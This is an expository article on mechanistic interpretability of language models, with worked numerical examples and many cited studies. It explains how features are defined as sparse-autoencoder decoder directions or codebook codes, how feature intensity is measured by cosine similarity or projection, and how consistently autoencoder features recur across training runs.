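# Interpretable features as directions or sets of codes, and how their strength is measured by cosine similarity

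## Activations, directions and codebooks

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering the computation a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The basic unit of such an explanation is the feature, a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this word is the name of a month". To find features, researchers first have to decide what kind of object inside a network counts as one. One answer is a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Another is an entry, or a group of entries, in a learned list of vectors called a codebook. Under both definitions, researchers can measure a feature's strength with cosine similarity, which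 is based on the angle between two vectors.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An activation vector is the list of numbers for one token at one place in the network. A list of *d* numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, called the activation space. A neuron here means a single position in the list.

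The network is a stack of layers, and a standard layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can draw on, then adds up information from them in those proportions. The second is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, usually into a much larger number of dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

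Neither part overwrites the vector that comes in. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ turns the incoming vector $h_{\ell-1}$ into $h_\ell$ in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

This running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. The formula omits the rescaling that most modern transformers apply just before each block, which brings the vector to a standard size. The block's output therefore depends mainly on the vector's direction.

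A researcher can take an activation vector from the residual stream after some layer, from the output of one attention head, or from an MLP block. These vectors are often in different spaces, and a feature found in one place may not exist in another.

### Length, dot product and cosine similarity

Nearly all the measurements use three quantities. To illustrate them, we can use an activation a = (3, 4) and a second vector c = (1, 0), which could be a feature direction or a code.

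The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a that is √(9 + 16) = 5, and for c it is 1. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results: 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

$$\cos(a, c) = \frac{a \cdot c}{\|a\|\,\|c\|} = \frac{3}{5 \times 1} = 0.6$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal), to 1 for vectors that point the same way. When c has length 1, the dot product of a and c equals the projection of a onto c, which is how far a extends along c's direction.

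Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6, because the vector gets longer without changing direction. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so a large dot product can come from close alignment, a long vector, or both.

### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks that it would be convenient if every neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons nearly do, but many respond to several different things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons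 seem to be common. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's behaviour.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows roughly exponentially with *d*. This overlap causes interference, in which a feature that is present also produces a small value along the directions of absent features.

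The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then estimates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds one direction per feature and b is a list of constants. For example, with b set to zero, three features can be represented in two dimensions by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

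- If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU removes the negatives, and the model recovers the strengths 1, 0, 0 exactly.
- If the first and second are both present at strength 1, then h = (0.5, 0.87), and the model recovers 0.5, 0.5, 0. It has the right features at half their strength.
- If all three are present, the directions cancel, h is zero, and nothing survives.

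So the packing works as long as the features seldom occur together. Most properties of text seldom do (few sentences involve both HTTP requests and dragons, for example), which is a large part of why superposition seems plausible in language models.

Superposition in large language models is plausible, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise without any shortage of space. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-or-off neuron, whose data contain four equally common features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two and the network divides its probability evenly between the two matching tokens, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training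 favours the lower loss, so the neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition.

### Sums of a few vectors from a long list

If features lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, one needs some way of finding those directions. Dictionary learning is the usual approach. It long predates language models, and neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to break natural images down into simple components. The idea is to describe each activation as a sum of a few vectors taken from a long list, the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write it as

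$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where x is the activation vector, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in x, and b is a fixed offset. For any given x, nearly all of the amounts should be zero. The list is typically much longer than the vector. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP block with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions for it.

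When there are more directions than dimensions, there is more than one way to write a vector as a sum of them. The three directions above add up to zero, so (1, 0) is the first direction taken once, but also the first taken twice plus the second and third taken once each. Requiring few nonzero amounts (sparsity) selects the shorter description. In practice, researchers get their dictionaries from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units.

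Sparsity narrows the choice but does not determine it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and that another dictionary may account for the same activations about as well. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they leaned towards the first view because similar features turned up in separately trained models.

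### Vector quantization

Dictionary learning lets each direction contribute to the sum in any amount. Vector quantization also uses a learned list of vectors, called the codebook, but each vector on the list, called a code, is either selected or not. In the best-known version, the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, the network replaces each vector with its nearest neighbour in the codebook and uses the replacement from then on, as *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) explains.

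Which code is nearest to an activation depends on the measure. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses a codebook to find concepts in a model's token representations, and measures nearness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the square of the straight-line distance. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) build codebooks into the layers of a transformer and use cosine similarity. They select the *k* most similar codes rather than one, and replace the activation with the sum of those codes.

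Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can select different codes for the same activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the codebook contains (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3). The first code points in the same direction as the activation, so its cosine similarity is 1, but its distance from the activation is 4. The second code has a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a distance of about 1.4. Cosine similarity therefore selects the first code, and Euclidean distance selects the second.

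Vector quantization replaces a whole activation vector with entries from a list. When engineers call a language model "quantized", they usually mean something else: they have stored its weights, the fixed numbers learned in training, in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory. That method rounds each number separately and has nothing to do with features. Vector quantization loses far more detail. An activation of 512 numbers at 4 bits each takes up 2,048 bits, while a choice of one code out of 1,024 takes 10, and eight such choices take at most 80. Tamkin and colleagues made a similar comparison for their own models and found that the codebooks transmit much less information than 4-bit activations would.

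### What counts as a feature

Saying that a feature is a property the network represents leaves open which object inside the network to point at. Bereska and Gavves call the notion "central yet elusive". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count four uses of the word in mechanistic interpretability:

- a single neuron;
- a linear direction, meaning a vector whose dot product with the activation varies systematically with some property;
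- an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, which they call the dominant current usage;
- a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a subnetwork that researchers hold causally responsible for some behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. They adopt a fifth definition, in which a feature is any subspace of the representation space (a line, a plane or something larger). Under it, showing that a feature means anything requires separate evidence.

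Other recent papers also differ in how they define a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and treats how such units relate to human concepts as a question to investigate. A feature in this second sense may turn out to be uninterpretable, which the first definition rules out.

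Barez and colleagues try to stay neutral by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. This definition allows for shapes other than straight lines, which models sometimes use. Bereska and Gavves describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and use the circle to do arithmetic with days. The definition also requires causal relevance, so a direction that activates on all the right texts does not qualify if changing the activation along it has no effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that this direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

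Two working definitions of a feature are concrete enough to use in measurement. The first defines a feature as a direction in activation space, usually a decoder column of a sparse autoencoder, which is the vector that one unit adds when the autoencoder reconstructs an activation. The second defines a feature as a code or a code set, meaning several codes, from one or more codebooks, that together represent one property. Codes are not named among the four uses that Joshi and colleagues list. The closest is the dictionary element, which differs mainly in that a decoder column can be added in any positive amount, whereas a code is added either in full or not at all. Neither definition includes the causal clause, so an experimenter has to test for causal relevance separately.

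### Feature intensity has no standard unit

Researchers also want to know how strongly an activation expresses a feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls this the feature activation, a single number for the extent to which a pattern is present in an input. Researchers have no agreed formula for it. Barez and colleagues describe the projection onto the feature direction as an approximate measure of strength. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually use the coefficient $f_i(x)$. The encoder computes it with its own weights and constants, so it may differ from the projection onto the decoder column. Cosine similarity is another candidate. With a codebook, the value is 1 if a code is selected and 0 if not, but the cosine similarity used to make the selection gives a graded measure.

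These measures can rank the same two activations in opposite orders. Take the direction (1, 0) and the activations (6, 8) and (4, 0). The projections are 6 and 4, so the first activation seems to express the feature more strongly. The cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the second does. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, treat the choice as a dial. Leaving aside some constants, they score an activation x against a direction w of length 1 as

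$$\|x\|^a \cos(x, w)$$

where a = 1 gives the dot product and a = 0 gives the cosine. With the dial at 0.5, the two activations score about 1.9 and 2.0, and the order has already flipped.

Even with a fixed formula, the numbers for two features may not be comparable. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a study of simple classifiers that work on activations, acknowledges this problem in its method for selecting sparse-autoencoder units. The units' outputs are not necessarily on the same scale, so the method may select a unit with large values that separates the classes poorly over one with small values that separates them well. Dividing each unit's output by its average, as the paper suggests, would help with the scale, but it wouldn't settle whether to measure projection or angle.

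## Features as decoder columns of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activation vectors from one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Each decoder column is a candidate feature direction, and researchers usually measure the feature's intensity by the column's coefficient.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder computes one coefficient per latent from the activation vector x:

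$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row, a vector with as many entries as x, and $b_i$ is a constant, the bias. Because of the ReLU, a latent is either inactive or active by some positive amount. The decoder then forms the dictionary sum, with its columns $d_i$ as the directions and $b_{\text{dec}}$ as the offset:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

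The vector x̂ is the reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of this form on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so many of an autoencoder's decoder columns can go unused even on a large sample.

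Training adjusts the rows, biases, columns and offset to make a loss small:

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients. This penalty enforces the sparsity that dictionary learning relies on.

The L1 penalty also makes coefficients too small. Suppose an activation is exactly 5 times one column of length 1, and only that latent is active, with coefficient f. The loss is then (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is smallest at a coefficient of 4.5, although the true amount is 5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their gated autoencoder uses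 one computation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their coefficients, and applies the penalty only to the first. In a one-layer language model, its reconstructions were about the right size overall, while those of the ordinary L1 version were too small, and became smaller as λ grew. Scaling the shrunken coefficients back up did not fully fix the problem, because the penalty can also distort the directions that the autoencoder learns.

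Other designs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty counts the active latents (the L0 penalty) instead of summing their coefficients. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained this kind of autoencoder on medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. Neither TopK nor JumpReLU penalizes the size of a coefficient, so both avoid this cause of shrinkage.

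### Why the column and the coefficient

The decoder column can be treated as the feature direction because it is what the latent adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation. If a latent has coefficient 5, the reconstruction includes 5 times that column. The encoder row is used to compute the coefficient. Templeton and colleagues call the columns, scaled to length 1, "feature directions" and the amounts "feature activations".

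There is some evidence that a latent activates more strongly on texts that fit its feature better. Templeton and colleagues picked four latents with straightforward interpretations and had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of each against a proposed description. It judged texts with strong activations highly consistent with the descriptions, and texts with weaker activations less so. One latent activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

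The meaning of a small coefficient is less clear. It could reflect the model's lower confidence that the concept is present, a less central example of the concept, interference between overlapping directions, or a flaw in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues list all these explanations without choosing between them. The coefficient seems to put texts in a sensible order, at least for latents like these four, but that doesn't mean a coefficient of 2 represents half as much of anything as a coefficient of 4.

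### The scale is a convention

For a ReLU autoencoder the coefficients don't even have a fixed scale. Take any positive number s. Multiply a latent's encoder row and bias by s, and divide its decoder column by s. Since ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for positive s, the coefficient grows by a factor of s, and the contribution stays the same:

$$s f_i(x) \cdot \frac{d_i}{s} = f_i(x)\, d_i$$

For example, suppose a latent has encoder row (0, 1.25), a bias of zero and decoder column (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For the activation (3, 4), the coefficient is 1.25 × 4 = 5 and the contribution is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Multiplying the row by s = 10 and dividing the column by s gives (0, 12.5) and (0.06, 0.08). The coefficient is then 50, but the contribution is still (3, 4), so the reconstruction does not determine whether this feature has intensity 5 or 50.

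This would also make the L1 penalty ineffective. With s = 0.1, the coefficient drops to 0.5 and the column grows to (6, 8). The penalty falls to a tenth of its former value, but the reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same. Without a constraint on column length, training would keep shrinking coefficients and lengthening columns.

The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1 during training, as Bricken and colleagues did. A coefficient then equals the length of the latent's contribution, which in the example is 5. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and penalize $f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$, the coefficient times the column's length. That product doesn't change under rescaling, and it equals the coefficient after the column is scaled to length 1, so the two conventions give intensities in the same unit.

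The unit-length convention also matters for TopK, because rescaling a single latent can move it into or out of the K largest. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number s and dividing every column by s changes neither the selection nor the reconstruction. Even with unit-length columns, the scale of the activations is still an arbitrary choice, and researchers often rescale them before training. Templeton and colleagues set the average squared length of an activation equal to its number of dimensions. Coefficients from two autoencoders are therefore comparable only if both used the same units for the activations.

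### Encoder rows point elsewhere

When feature directions are at right angles, projecting an activation onto a feature's decoder column measures how much of that feature is present. Under superposition the directions are not at right angles, so a feature's encoder row need not equal its decoder column.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has two decoder columns of length 1, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains only feature 2, at strength 5. The activation is 5d₂ = (3, 4). Its cosine similarity with d₁ is 0.6, and its projection onto d₁ is 3, although feature 1 is absent. An encoder that used the decoder columns as its rows, with no biases, would output coefficients of 3 and 5, and the reconstruction would be 3d₁ + 5d₂ = (6, 4) instead of (3, 4).

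The encoder row (1, −0.75) avoids the mistake. Its dot product with (3, 4) is 3 − 3 = 0, and its dot product with d₁ is 1, so it responds fully to feature 1 and ignores feature 2. The matching row for feature 2 is (0, 1.25), the one from the scale example. These rows also separate the features when both are present:

| Activation | Contents | Projections onto d₁ and d₂ | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
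| (3, 4) | 5d₂ | 3 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| (5, 4) | 2d₁ + 5d₂ | 5 and 6.2 | 2 and 5 |

A coefficient is therefore not a projection onto the decoder column. A bias alone could not fix the problem. A bias of −3 on a latent with row (1, 0) turns it off for this activation, but the latent would also be inactive when feature 1 had strength 2, and would wrongly output 3 if feature 2 appeared at strength 10.

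*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes a feature's decoder column as a representation direction and its encoder row as a detection direction. The decoder column approximates the direction along which the network represents the feature, while the encoder row should be the direction that best distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. With more features than dimensions, no encoder row can be at right angles to every other feature, so the best row is a compromise that depends on which features tend to occur together.

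The 2023 replication trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. This evidence is old and comes from a very small model. The training code also had a bug that let the column lengths drift, which the author thought might have affected other results. The median excludes about 60% of the latents, which were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder vectors were nearly identical to one another, but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions.

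*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the same cosine in two public collections of autoencoders. In Gemma Scope, on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average for a layer was about 0.8, but it fell to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth. The vectors (1, −0.75) and (1, 0) in the example also have a cosine of 0.8, and confusing them turned a 0 into a 3. Researchers who report a "feature vector" should therefore specify which of the two they mean.

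### Comparing two lists of vectors

To test whether decoder columns are real objects in the network or products of one training run, one can compare them with vectors that the network is known to use, or with the columns from another run. Shuffling the latents gives the same autoencoder, so the order of the columns carries no information, and either comparison must begin by deciding which vectors to pair.

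Mean-max cosine similarity takes each vector in one list, finds its most similar vector in the other, and averages. For N reference vectors $u_i$ and a list of learned vectors $r_j$ it is

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Several reference vectors may share the same best match. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each vector with a different partner, chosen to make the total similarity as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find this pairing.

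Mean-max similarity and one-to-one matching can give very different scores. Suppose the true features are d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an autoencoder has learned (0.8, 0.6, 0), which lies between them, and (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to both. The first learned vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with d₁ and 0.96 with d₂. Mean-max similarity uses this vector for both features and gives (0.8 + 0.96)/2 = 0.88. One-to-one matching can use it only once, so the best pairing scores (0.96 + 0)/2 = 0.48. The autoencoder has learned a blend of the two features instead of each one separately, which lowers the matching score but leaves mean-max similarity high.

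Real dictionaries seldom produce such a gap. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaced best matches with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two lists are similar in kind, the choice between the matching methods therefore depends mostly on principle and on how much computation each needs.

### Recovering vectors that the network is known to use

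An ordinary transformer comes with no list of correct feature directions to compare a sparse autoencoder's decoder columns against. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose weights supply such a list. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active for each token. Each active neuron adds its own fixed value vector to the block's output, scaled by its activity. The output is therefore a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, with positive coefficients, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes.

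These neurons are also much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons from its strongest examples, then predict from the description alone which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

They then trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of the middle block. It had 8,192 latents and K = 8, matching the block, so it could have learned the correct dictionary. The mean-max cosine similarity with the true value vectors was 0.465 for its decoder columns and 0.410 for its encoder rows. Random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder learned something about the true vectors, but on average it didn't get close to them. With other values of K and other kinds of sparsity,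 the decoder scored between 0.365 and 0.469.

A transcoder did much better. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the output from the output itself. The transcoder's output vectors scored 0.709 against the true value vectors. Its normalised error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the autoencoder, even though the autoencoder is given the output it has to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can reach a low error with columns that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation, and that having to reproduce the block's behaviour rules out many of those solutions. The transcoder still did better when its K differed from the block's, so its advantage doesn't seem to come merely from having the same architecture.

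The average may come from a mixture of well-recovered and entirely missed neurons, which would be a different kind of failure from missing all of them by the same angle. The model is also tiny, with five layers and trained on simple children's stories, and larger models may behave differently. Even so, the test is hard to dismiss, because it gave the autoencoder about as favourable a setting as one could design. In particular, the autoencoder already had the right number of active latents, so a wrong number can't explain the failure. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed with toy data that if an autoencoder activates too many or too few latents, its columns become mixtures of features that tend to occur together. The average absolute cosine between pairs of columns was lowest when the number was right, which suggests choosing the number that minimises this average.

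### Transcoder features and feed-forward vectors

An ordinary MLP block, or feed-forward layer, also has value vectors, but many of its neurons are active at once and many are polysemantic. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared the 9,216 value vectors in one layer of Gemma-2-2B with the 16,384 output vectors of a transcoder for the same layer. After inspecting sample pairs by hand, they chose to count vectors as aligned above a cosine similarity of 0.9 and unaligned below 0.3.

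By that standard, 66% of the transcoder's features had no counterpart among the neurons, and only 3.2% had a close one. Of the neurons, 41% had no counterpart in the transcoder and 5.7% had a close one. The close matches number 527 in both cases, but the percentages differ because the transcoder has more features than there are neurons.

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch between transcoder features and neurons. The transcoder may have broken polysemantic neurons down into simpler features, which should point in new directions, or it may have learned features that the layer does not have. The mismatch alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because if superposition is common, even a perfect transcoder should fail to match individual neurons. The sparse transformer is useful because its neurons are a plausible reference list of the layer's features. Ye and colleagues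 also give some reason to doubt the first explanation. When one of them labelled 50 features from each source without knowing the source, nearly equal numbers expressed a concept: 8 for the plain neurons, 9 for a sparse autoencoder and 11 for the transcoder.

### Agreement between training runs

Without a reference list of features, one can train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting weights and check whether the decoder columns match. If they conflict, at most one of the two sets can be the correct list of features. A match is weaker evidence and doesn't prove that the columns are features of the network, because both runs can share a bias.

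Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two TopK autoencoders trained on the same text in the same order. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small research model. They matched the latents one-to-one, separately by encoder and by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in a given one had no counterpart in any of the others.

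Some of these unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had an alignment of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. So one run can find an interpretable feature that another misses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

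Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported a more optimistic result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also matched columns one-to-one, but averaged the absolute cosines instead of counting matches above a threshold. The average was about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. The two results can be partly reconciled, because an average of 0.80 can include a minority of very poor matches. In one pair of runs, about 8% of the matched pairs had a cosine below 0.34. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents at a different place in the network, required agreement only between decoder columns, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

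Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found TopK among the most stable and the ordinary ReLU version less stable. It seems unwise to assume that either ranking holds generally.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that agreement should be possible, using a theorem about dictionaries in which no two different sparse combinations produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both rebuild suitable data with no error, using at most k columns at a time, they must contain the same columns up to order and scale. For n columns, the theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 for a toy dictionary with n = 16 and k = 3, and vastly more for a dictionary of ordinary size. In an experiment with a toy dictionary of the same size, 50,000 examples were enough for a TopK autoencoder to match the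 true columns with a score of 0.97, so the theorem's number is far from necessary. The theorem also requires zero error, whereas the autoencoder in the sparse transformer test had a normalised error of 0.038, which evidently allowed a very different dictionary.

In Song and colleagues' data, more frequent latents recurred more reliably across runs. The average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.514 for the rarest group to 0.964 for the most frequent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that frequency alone predicts stability weakly. Given one stable and one unstable latent, ranking by frequency identified the stable one 61% of the time, while combining six statistics from a single run did so 87% of the time. Neighbour crowding alone did so 81 to 86% of the time, depending on how many runs were used to define stability. The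 number of active latents, K, mattered even more. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at K = 64 and 56% at K = 128, but almost none were at K = 256.

Researchers can also change the training to make runs agree. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the free scale of each latent and part to the encoder and decoder being free to point in different directions. Aligning the encoder and decoder raised agreement between runs for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. However, the example with d₁ and d₂ suggests that this may have a drawback, since an encoder row that matches its decoder column too closely will pick up interference from overlapping features.

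The features in a dictionary also depend partly on the text chosen to train it. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, and these explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders. They contained latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

All these comparisons assume that similar columns mean similar features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that they may not. Even if the reconstruction is exact, two latents can have nearly parallel columns but be active on different texts, or have very different columns but be active on the same ones. Column similarity also doesn't determine how similar their effects on the model's output are, because later layers can change the angle between two directions. In practice, these measures often agree. *Sparse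 Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two autoencoders for GPT-2 and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, column similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents activated. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.71. A high cosine between columns is therefore good evidence of a shared feature, though a particular pair can be an exception.

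### Wider dictionaries

Adding a column to a dictionary can raise the best-match score for a reference vector but never lower it. Some of this increase is chance. In 256 dimensions, a random direction's highest cosine similarity is about 0.24 among 8,192 random candidates and about 0.27 among 131,072. Some also comes from having several imperfect copies of the same feature. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the dictionary width at the true number of neurons partly to make scores comparable across methods.

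Agreement between runs tends to fall as an autoencoder gets more latents. Song and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 160 latents on synthetic data that had only 80 true features. Its latents matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, an autoencoder can cover each true feature in several acceptable ways, and different runs find different ones. When the autoencoder had too few latents, 80 for 800 features, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. Paulo and Belrose also found that the fraction of latents shared between runs shrank as they added latents.

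There is no agreed number of real features, so one can't simply pick the right width for an autoencoder. The study of GPT-2 autoencoders compared one with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Many latents in the larger autoencoder had a near-copy in the smaller, but a long tail had none, including 657 that the study classified as new. Some mismatch was inevitable because 1,536 columns cannot all have separate matches among 768. When a report says that a wide dictionary "contains" the features of a narrow one, it is worth also asking how many of the wide dictionary's features appear in the narrow one.

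### Features that need more than one direction

Different runs may also produce different columns because a feature spans several dimensions rather than a single direction. Two autoencoders could find the same plane but place their columns differently within it. The title *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes this possibility.

The days of the week, which some language models represent around a circle, are the standard example. If the circle has radius 1 and lies in a plane, an autoencoder could describe every point on it exactly with four columns, pointing right, left, up and down, with at most two active at a time. But a point halfway between right and up would then need two coefficients of 0.71, which have an L1 norm of 1.41. With a column pointing straight at that point, one coefficient of 1 is enough. The L1 penalty therefore favours a separate column for each part of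 the circle.

If only one column is active at a time, keeping the error below 5% everywhere on the circle takes 63 columns, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with its neighbours. Covering a sphere to the same accuracy takes at least 1,600. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that when fewer columns can be active together than the feature has dimensions, the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The L1 loss pushes training towards using one column at a time. They also trained five standard kinds of autoencoder, including TopK, on a circle, a sphere and a helix placed in a 64-dimensional space. Each kind spread the shapes over tens to hundreds of nearly parallel columns.

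It is less clear how often this happens in language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the pattern for the days of the week, where each latent was active over a limited stretch of the shape and overlapped with its neighbours. However, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for nearly parallel decoder columns in Gemma Scope autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found few. In some of these autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and those that were active were not typical latents. Near-duplicates were much more common in autoencoders for Inception-v1, an image classifier.

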